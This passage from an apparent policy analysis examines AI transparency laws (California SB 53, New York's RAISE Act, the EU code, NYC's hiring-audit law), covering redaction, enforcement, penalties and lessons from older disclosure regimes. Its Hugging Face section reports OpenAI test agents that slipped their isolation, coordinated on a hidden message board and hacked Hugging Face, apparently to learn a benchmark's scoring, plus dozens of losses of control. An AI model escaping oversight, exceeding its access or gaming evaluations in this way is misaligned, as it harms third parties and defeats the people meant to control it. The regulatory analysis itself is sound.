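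DIGIT could get some of the same information with a safer clause: "State the criterion you applied before release, who applied it and whether the model met it." Developers would then have to report a decision but not defend it. *X Corp.* does not rule out such a clause, since a company's existing policies may be commercial speech even when its reasons for them are not. The state frontier laws already require both kinds of disclosure. Developers must publish a safety framework, which mostly covers their own procedures, but they must also justify material changes to it. The second requirement is easier to challenge in court because it compels developers to give reasons.

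Courts outside the West need not follow the Ninth Circuit. A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably go to the Second Circuit, which applied *Zauderer* in 2001 to a Vermont law on labels for products containing mercury. Companies could challenge a federal rule in the D.C. Circuit, where the conflict-minerals decision is precedent. The compute and evaluation clauses would be harder to defend there unless they required disclosure on a label or in an advertisement.

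Of the three clauses, the one requiring evaluation results would give readers the most information they could check. A candid explanation of risks might reveal more about a developer's judgment, but the developer's lawyers would have good reason to make it bland. An agency that wants both should write them as separate clauses, so that one can remain in force if a court strikes down the other. The Ninth Circuit sent the emissions law back to the trial court to decide whether the valid parts can survive without the invalid one. If they cannot, companies may no longer have to report even their own emissions.

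### Documents that go only to the regulator

Sending a document only to the regulator reduces the legal risk but does not eliminate it. Oregon's drug law is an imperfect guide because the state can publish what it receives, even trade secrets if it finds that publication is in the public interest. Partoftheappeal reads the *Stolfi* decision to mean that reports to government face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they require a political or ideological statement. A confidential technical account of the remaining risk might then face a less strict test, especially if the rule required estimates and evidence and avoided the word "acceptable".

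Confidentiality helps more with trade secrets, because a secret keeps most of its value if only officials see it. It also means DIGIT could not justify the requirement by saying that the file helps customers choose a model. DIGIT would have to show that its staff need the file to supervise developers.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The requirement burdened donors' freedom of association, yet officials had hardly ever used the forms to start an investigation, and the attorney general's office had exposed nearly 2,000 of them on its website. AI developers' reports do not name political supporters, so the burden is smaller, but developers could make a similar argument against a regulator that never reads the files it collects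 or cannot keep them secure.

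## Who receives the documents and what may be withheld

A report that goes only to a regulator is easier to defend in court than a public one, and it can contain more detail. A developer can tell officials exactly which flaw in a hospital's software its model found, but publishing that information would also reveal the flaw to criminals. An agency therefore has to know who will read a document before it can decide how much detail to require.

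Suppose a model took over a test network in 4 of 10 attempts, and its developer later found that the safeguards missed some harmful requests written in Portuguese. Four kinds of reader could each use a different version of that finding.

| Reader | Useful version | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The model crossed the hacking threshold, and the developer added safeguards before release | Compare the release with the published framework; put pressure on the company or on politicians |
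| A company building on the model | The safeguards are weaker in Portuguese | Add a filter of its own or choose another model |
| An outside researcher | The test setup, the transcripts and access to the model | Repeat the test and dispute the result |
| The regulator | The wording that gets past the safeguards and the flaws the model used | Look for omissions in the public version; warn other agencies; open an investigation |

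The frontier AI laws of California and New York provide for only two of these readers, the public and the state. Business customers and researchers get whatever the public gets. The EU's documentation form has a column for companies that build on a model but none for researchers, who are often best able to find mistakes. A popular model has thousands of business customers, so its developer has to assume that anything it sends them will leak.

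### What a developer may remove from a public document

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework or transparency report when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. New York's amended act has the same rule in nearly the same words (New York State Senate).

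Avoiding embarrassment is not a listed reason for withholding information, but the developer decides for itself what it needs to remove. It can also shorten its description of what it removed if a fuller one would reveal what it is trying to protect. "Character" probably means the kind of information removed, which may not include the amount, so a reader who sees "removed for cybersecurity reasons" might not learn how much the developer removed.

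Neither act requires the developer to give the state the unredacted text. New York's bill, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general see the full safety plan, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. The version the governor first signed required developers to send a copy to the attorney general and homeland security officials but allowed developers to redact it, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. The 2026 amendments removed the requirement to send even a redacted copy. An official who doubts a redaction now has to ask for the full text or open an investigation to get it.

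*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify what they claim, but officials can't verify much when the evidence is redacted. DIGIT could fix this by rule, but California's Office of Emergency Services could not.

In the EU, developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the code of practice give the AI Office their full framework and a full report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office therefore receives more information than American regulators do. The European public is entitled to less than the American public, but in practice it can read whatever a developer posts on its website to comply with California's law.

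### What only the state sees

Large developers must also send both states regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that provision among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy the bill's opponents. In California, developers now file the summaries confidentially through the same portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

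Public-records laws normally let anyone request an agency's documents. California's SB 53 and New York's *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Legislature, 2026) both exempt these filings, but they differ on who else in government may see them.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports are exempt | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt |
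| Staff who may read internal-use summaries | Those with a specific need to know | Those with authorization |
| Who else may receive incident reports | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | Any other governmental entity |
| Who else may receive internal-use summaries | The act names nobody | Any other governmental entity |
| Security and trade-secret risks of sharing | The state must "strongly consider" them | DIGIT may consider them |
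| Yearly report to lawmakers and the governor | From January 2027, anonymized totals on incidents | From January 2028, the same, plus anything DIGIT considers relevant to model safety |

California's Legislature justified the secrecy, as the state constitution requires, by finding that publishing some of the information in the filings could endanger people or hinder the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a report while engineers are still repairing the damage. But the exemption has no end date, and the reason is weaker three years later.

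Outsiders will probably learn little from the yearly reports. So few companies train frontier models that any detailed account of an incident would identify the developer, and an account vague enough to hide the developer would be of little use. California's report also leaves out the internal-use summaries. DIGIT could include some findings from them in its own report, as long as it protects trade secrets and security.

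### The Hugging Face break-in

Internal use became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, but it had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack, which lasted several days.

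A transparency report would not have warned anyone about this model, because developers must issue one only when they deploy a model. Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and sharing it with an outside evaluator doesn't count. A company's published framework must describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but it doesn't have to identify which models are running or what they can do.

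California's incident-reporting duty, already in force that July, may not have applied either. The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

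Public accounts of the break-in mention no injuries and no damage on that scale, which leaves the last category. That category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. But a lawyer could argue that the agents found a hole in their isolation and deceived nobody. The Assembly committee notes that lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, so the law can fail to cover a serious near miss. Ziosi writes that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

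That makes the internal-use summary the most likely way for a state to learn about such a model in advance, but it also has gaps. A developer has to summarize "any assessment" it has made, so one that hasn't yet assessed a new model has nothing to send. Summaries are usually due every three months, and a model could go from its first tests to a break-in between two filings. Because the filings are exempt from public records requests, the public also can't use one to find out whether OpenAI sent California anything about the attack.

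The public learned only what was disclosed voluntarily. Outside experts soon demanded details, and on July 24 OpenAI promised a technical report without saying when it would appear, Fortune (2026) reported. The company published it on August 26, the same day that two independent research firms published theirs, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

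OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder. METR's outside investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. The difference matters for prevention because a developer that believed the first account might secure its answer keys without reducing the agents' interest in the scoring. A regulator with only OpenAI's early account would have had no reason to doubt it.

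### Sharing New York's files with other states

Most states have no frontier AI law, so they receive no reports. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with them through an existing platform for financial regulation. DIGIT is well placed to try this because it belongs to a financial regulator, and state financial regulators already exchange confidential records about companies that operate in several states. New York law also appears to permit it, because the RAISE Act lets DIGIT send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, without limiting the recipients to New York agencies.

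Reporting a model's dangerous capabilities could be very useful in some cases. For example, if a developer reported that its model could break into a common type of water-plant controller, officials in Ohio could check their plants before anyone attacked them.

Confidentiality is the most serious difficulty. New York's act exempts a shared report from New York's public-records law, but if a journalist requested the report from Ohio, officials there would have to apply Ohio's law. DIGIT could require a confidentiality agreement before sharing a report, though a state agency can't always contract out of its duties under a records statute. Developers worried about disclosure might also send New York vaguer summaries, which would leave every state less informed.

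The platform also connects the wrong officials. A state banking department may have no one who can judge a report about a model that evaded monitoring. California and Illinois send their AI reports to emergency management agencies, which would need their own access to the platform. California also might not be able to share its reports with New York in return. Its act allows incident reports to go to "appropriate state agencies", which may or may not include New York's, and doesn't provide for sharing internal-use summaries.

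DIGIT could start by sharing only incident reports, and only with California and Illinois, whose agencies handle similar documents and have a legal reason to protect them. Ohio would not benefit, but New York could test the arrangement before sending descriptions of dangerous models to dozens of offices.

### When secrecy is worth its cost

Developers have the strongest security case for withholding information that an attacker could use immediately, such as an unrepaired software flaw or a phrase that switches off a safeguard. Outside readers lose little without these details, because they can judge a test from its conditions and score. The security case is much weaker for withholding the score, the number of attempts or the date the developer noticed a problem.

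Many facts fall between these extremes. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* mentions alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. An exact account of how a company's monitoring failed could help the next attacker and embarrass the company. Someone reading a redacted paragraph can't tell whether the developer withheld it for security or to avoid embarrassment.

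The need for secrecy also fades as engineers repair the flaws. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had as much reason as anyone to fear a second attack, but by July 25 he was asking OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them. Such defenders need more detail than the public does, and neither state law mentions them.

Regulators can make up for some of the lost outside checking, but only if they read what they receive. Confidential filings could easily end up like the health software cards behind hospital logins, with no public evidence that anyone opened them. DIGIT could reduce this risk without revealing trade secrets by stating in its yearly report how many summaries it received, how many it questioned and how many developers changed something as a result.

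### What a rule can require of a redaction

An agency can't remove grounds for redaction that a statute allows, but DIGIT could define what a developer must disclose about each redaction. The entries in this table are invented.

| Requirement | Poor notice | Useful notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Cybersecurity | Describes two flaws in hospital software that the manufacturer has not yet repaired |
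| Extent | None given | Three of the eleven pages on hacking tests |
| Unredacted copy | The developer keeps it | DIGIT received it on the day of publication |
| End date | None | When the manufacturer repairs the flaws, or after six months unless DIGIT agrees to an extension |

Disclosing the reason for a redaction and how much was removed helps the public most. Readers who know that the missing pages describe two flaws can still trust the test scores around them. They can also start asking questions if they learn that a developer removed its entire chapter on loss of control. Officials can use the unredacted copy to check that the stated reason is true. Without that copy, a developer could call anything a cybersecurity matter and expect nobody to check.

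Collecting unredacted copies would make DIGIT a target for hackers. Officials could instead read the most dangerous material in full at the developer's offices, without taking a copy. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked similarly, spending six days in total at OpenAI.

Their report also states that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The investigators had seen more than they could publish, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's word that the redactions were harmless. A rule could ask any outside evaluator who worked on a redacted report whether the same is true, and require the developer to publish the answer even if the evaluator says that important information was removed.

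California can't adopt such a rule without a new law. But most large developers will probably publish one document for both states, in which case Californians would get New York's redaction notices too.

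## Checking and enforcing what developers publish

Officials can learn from a redaction notice what a developer left out of a document. They also need ways to detect when a developer has published nothing, has published something false or is ignoring its own framework. A missing document is the easiest to spot, as long as officials know which companies must publish one. Catching a false statement usually requires comparing it with internal records. When a company breaks a promise in its framework, sometimes only the employees who were supposed to keep it know.

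| Method | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years; DIGIT publishes a list of filers | Disclosure statement every year | Developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| Access to records | Attorney general's subpoena | Attorney general's subpoena | Outside auditors, from 2028 | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model |
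| Outside audits | No duty | No duty | Every year from 2028 | Independent evaluators under the code of practice, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on severe risks; an anonymous channel inside large developers | General employment law; the attorney general's anonymous portal | General employment law | EU whistleblower law; a channel to the AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes | For models with systemic risk |

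New York's list of filers will show which large developers have registered, but it won't include a company that estimates its training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the law's threshold. DIGIT would have to check that estimate to find out whether the company should have registered. California has no list, so its officials must work out which companies the state's law covers.

A signed statement makes a named person answerable for a claim. New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, already requires senior executives at banks and insurers to sign a yearly statement about their company's compliance with the department's cybersecurity rule. The ten topics for safety frameworks in California and New York do not include a signed statement. DIGIT could probably add this requirement under its power to require further reports.

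The AI Office has the strongest inspection powers of the four regimes, and the EU can fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading answers. American officials generally have to open an investigation first. California's attorney general sent OpenAI subpoenas after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, OpenAI had produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is the state's account, but it shows how long a regulator can wait for records it has no routine right to see.

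Employees can report things that no document would reveal, such as a test that the company skipped. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that allows anonymous reports, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who overheard that the company had skipped a test would have to rely on other laws for protection.

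Incidents let officials check a company's claims against what happened. The California complaint says that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under constant oversight, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Illinois is relying on outside audits, which New York City has already tried requiring for a different kind of AI. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates about the tools at least ten business days before using them. The council left the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to write and enforce the rules.

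The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool that screens résumés selects 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, so the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.84. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

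Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The notice includes a second example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be sued under other laws. The rule also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the résumé example, only the ratio for Native American women, who are 17 of about 2,570 applicants, falls below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An auditor could leave that ratio out, but the summary would still have to justify the omission and give the group's size and selection rate.

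The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", but the department's definition of that phrase considerably narrowed the law's reach. A tool falls under the rule only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

Suppose two retailers use the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decision, an interview 30 percent and a work sample 30 percent, so it needs an audit. The second gives all three equal weight, so it needs no audit, although the score could easily decide who gets the job. Only the employer can see these weights, and many managers never write them down. The first retailer could avoid the audit by changing its hiring policy and keeping the same software.

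The department revised its first draft in December 2022, partly to give the definition of a covered tool "greater focus". It finished the rule in April 2023, after a second round of comments. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

### What researchers could find

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as job applicants would. In October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

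The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Eleven had posted both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The researchers also wrote to the employers to catch anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring its duties. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't work out how many are violating the law because nobody knows how many it covers.

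Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fail that rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, but they had a financial reason to. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio on a public website could help plaintiffs win a discrimination case worth much more.

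Gerchick and colleagues later tried to collect every published audit. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers had erased earlier results by posting new audits at the same web address. Many applicants had not given their race or sex, and the researchers showed that allowing for this missing data could cause tools that appeared to pass the four-fifths rule to fail it.

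### The Comptroller's audit of the city

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but they rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

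The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditors' independence and the data they used. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped them judge the statistics.

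Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had published lists of employers with audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The department had therefore checked only employers that had already disclosed an audit. It also did not track when audits expired, although employers must stop using a tool once its audit is more than a year old.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because an agency that waits for complaints under a law with such an unclear scope would see little evidence of violations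 even if they were common.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that it does. Either way, the department needs no special power to read employers' websites. It may soon be more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the FTC and has shown an early interest in algorithmic decisions.

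### From hiring tools to frontier models

Frontier developers have less freedom than employers to decide that a law doesn't cover them. The state laws set thresholds for computing and revenue, which companies have to track anyway. Few companies exceed both, so DIGIT could read every framework that large developers publish, while the city department could not visit every employer. A missing framework would be easy to notice because the companies are well known.

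Once the law covers developers, they do have discretion over what they must report. They decide whether a change to a model is substantial, whether an internal memo counts as a risk assessment, and whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. If California receives no incident reports from a developer for a year, the developer may have had no incidents, or its lawyers may have decided that every escape from a test environment fell outside the definition. Like the Cornell researchers, the state cannot tell which explanation is correct.

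DIGIT could reduce that uncertainty by requiring a short statement every quarter, even from developers with nothing to report. Each developer would list any event in which a model got around its controls and explain why the developer did or did not treat the event as a critical safety incident. A developer that left out a serious event would then have made a false statement to the state. The city could similarly have required employers that use scoring software but claim an exemption to file their reasons.

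Local Law 144's audits are a weaker guide to what Illinois's auditors will do, because a bias audit calculates a few ratios from a formula in a rule, while a frontier auditor has to judge whether a company followed its own safety promises. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that even for the simpler bias audit, the city's rules left auditors or standards bodies to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city bars auditors from holding a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but employers still choose and pay them. Illinois's law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), so the state's agency has about a year before the first audits to publish guidance on evidence and access.

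Local Law 144 makes employers publish numbers that could be used against them, without defining which numbers are unacceptable. The frontier laws likewise make developers publish assessments of their own risks without setting a maximum risk. A developer that finds a serious problem may leave it out of its report for fear of how it would look in a lawsuit, so officials need some way to see the tests that the developer chose not to summarize.

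### Penalties and the chance of paying them

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

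The table applies these maximums to a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, about the level at which the states' heavier duties begin, and to one that earns $17 billion in a quarter, or $68 billion a year at that pace. The last column multiplies each penalty by a 1-in-17 chance of detection to represent a regulator that makes little effort to find violations. That is roughly the city department's detection rate for the potential violations that the Comptroller found.

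| Maximum penalty | Revenue of $500 million a year | Revenue of $17 billion a quarter | Average cost at a 1-in-17 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York) | 17.5 hours of revenue | 8 minutes of revenue | $59,000 |
| $3 million (later violations in New York) | 53 hours | 23 minutes | $176,000 |
| EU maximum | €15 million, or at least 11 days | $2.04 billion, or 11 days | €880,000 for the smaller developer; $120 million for the larger |

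Suppose testing a model properly would cost $2 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the tests if it faced a single $1 million penalty, even if it were certain to be caught. In the EU, the larger developer would do better to run the tests if its chance of being fined the maximum were above 0.1 percent. For the smaller developer, the chance would have to be a little over 10 percent.

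Delay can cost a company more than testing. The larger company takes in about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise its revenue by 1 percent, each day's delay would cost it about $1.85 million, nearly twice the maximum penalty for a first violation in New York. Even if a regulator caught every violation, the penalty could not offset what the company would save by avoiding the delay, so a higher chance of detection helps the states much less than it helps the EU.

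The comparison somewhat overstates the EU's penalties. The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so a company growing very quickly would face a smaller maximum than the table shows. If the larger developer had earned $6.8 billion the year before, its maximum would be $204 million. The Commission would also rarely impose the maximum for a poorly completed form.

State penalties can also add up. Ten separate violations in New York would cost up to $28 million, but the act is unclear about how to count them. A false sentence repeated in three transparency reports could be one violation or three. Wright and colleagues noticed the same gap in Local Law 144, which does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. DIGIT could at least publish its view of how to count violations, although the attorney general and the courts would make the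 final decision on most penalties.

The table also leaves out court orders. An order to stop using a model could cost the larger developer far more than either state's fine.

### Enforcement so far

New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January 1, 2027. To prepare, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit on November 17, 2026. EconoTimes reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office, will lead the unit and that hiring is under way. The unit will also investigate potential harms from AI and work on policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). DIGIT will receive the filings and the attorney general will bring most of the cases, so the two offices will need a procedure for referring suspicious reports.

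The first prominent accusation under California's SB 53 came from a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, and it did not think this model could.

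The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk level. But the dispute depends on what OpenAI meant by a sentence it wrote. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a court should accept the developer's reading of an ambiguous promise or an ordinary reader's. If courts accept the developer's reading, developers can easily defend themselves by pointing to ambiguity in their own promises. California has announced no case over the allegation.

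California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that he accused it of stonewalling state investigations.

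The caption of the complaint cites two older laws, California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state base a claim on a violation of another statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and if those policies were part of its published framework, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53. But the state could win on deception or nuisance without any court deciding what SB 53 requires.

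The older laws also offer stronger remedies. A court can order a company to end a public nuisance, and the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so the penalties for many violations can total much more than SB 53's $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

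According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 required OpenAI to report such an event to the state as a loss of control only if it caused death or injury.

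## What older disclosure laws achieved

Stronger enforcement would make developers' documents more complete and accurate, but someone still has to act on them. American factories, restaurants and listed companies have been subject to disclosure laws for decades, long enough for researchers to study whether people act on the information disclosed.

### The case against mandates, and a condition for success

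In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue that disclosure laws usually fail, and they attribute this to lawmakers, companies and readers. Lawmakers like disclosure because it looks like a solution and requires little of them. Companies have no reason to do more than the text requires. Readers often lack the time or knowledge to use the information, especially for unfamiliar choices such as a mortgage or a medical treatment. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that mandates often harm the people lawmakers wanted to help.

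Ben-Shahar (2014) argues in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) instead want legislators to take on the harder work of deciding which problems need a serious regulatory response and then finding one that would help.

*Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, argues that the thesis claims too much and ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. The thesis is certainly very broad. A washing label in a shirt and a 50,000-word company report are both mandated disclosures, and there is little reason to expect both to work or both to fail.

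In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) compared eight disclosure systems, including financial reporting, nutrition labels and workplace hazard notices. They argue that a system works when the information becomes part of how users make decisions, and the companies disclosing it notice the change and respond. For example, disclosing restaurant inspection results works only if diners see the results and avoid dirty restaurants, and the owners realize why they are losing customers and clean their kitchens.

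### Toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Manufacturers above a certain size must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for every facility. The inventory doesn't cap emissions, but reported releases fell 45 percent between 1988 and 1995, according to Lori Snyder's paper in EPA's 2004 workshop volume, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions*.

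Some evidence suggests that public pressure contributed. In the same volume, Kraft, Abel and Stephan compared states between 1991 and 1997. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had a higher ratio of facilities that cut their releases to facilities that increased them. They also cite a survey in which over half of corporate leaders acknowledged that community activists had influenced their companies. Home buyers seem to use the figures too. The EPA added power plants and several other industries to the inventory in 2000, and Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) found that home prices near the newly listed plants fell immediately.

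But the 45 percent is a fall in reported pounds, and a facility can report less without polluting much less. A plant that uses a listed chemical without making or processing it has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,200. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and releases the same share, its reported emissions fall to zero, while its actual emissions fall by only about 6 percent, to 3,960 pounds.

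The national data rarely show why a facility stopped reporting. Massachusetts's version of the law includes an optional question asking for the reason. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses the state's data to estimate how much reporting thresholds distort the conclusions people draw. An agency can easily copy that question. If a developer registers with New York's DIGIT one year and not the next, the office should ask whether it stopped training large models or only changed how it counts.

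Measurement is another weakness. Many facilities estimate their releases, using different methods, so a facility can report a reduction just by changing its formula. Pounds are also a poor measure of danger. A plant that replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 1,000 pounds of a potent carcinogen reports a 90 percent reduction. If the replacement isn't on the list, the reported reduction is even larger.

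Even the real part of the decline may have other causes. Nobody had collected comparable national figures before the inventory, so researchers can't check whether releases were already falling. Other regulations also changed in those years. In one survey, facilities most often gave regulatory compliance and employee health as their reasons for cutting releases. A grant report published by the EPA describes a study of about 31,000 plants, in which those required by their states to plan how they would prevent pollution cut their releases by more than the others. That result is relevant to safety frameworks, which are also compulsory plans, though a state can check a plan for a chemical process against measured emissions.

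Disclosure probably explains some of the fall, but nobody can say how much. Bennear points out in a later presentation that the inventory's data also help governments and private groups decide where to direct their resources, even if no facility changes its behavior.

### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to put inspection results in restaurant windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned a card with an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the number instead of a letter.

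Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspections of 13,544 restaurants with tax records. Before restaurants had to display grade cards, their revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene scores. Afterward, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A restaurants and 0.7 percent at B restaurants, and fell by 1 percent at C restaurants. Average hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points. This is the sequence Weil and colleagues describe, in which customers react first and owners then respond.

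Some of the improvement in scores came from lenient inspectors. After the grade cards appeared, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking occasional violations to spare restaurants a B. But they also found evidence in hospital records that kitchens had become safer, since admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

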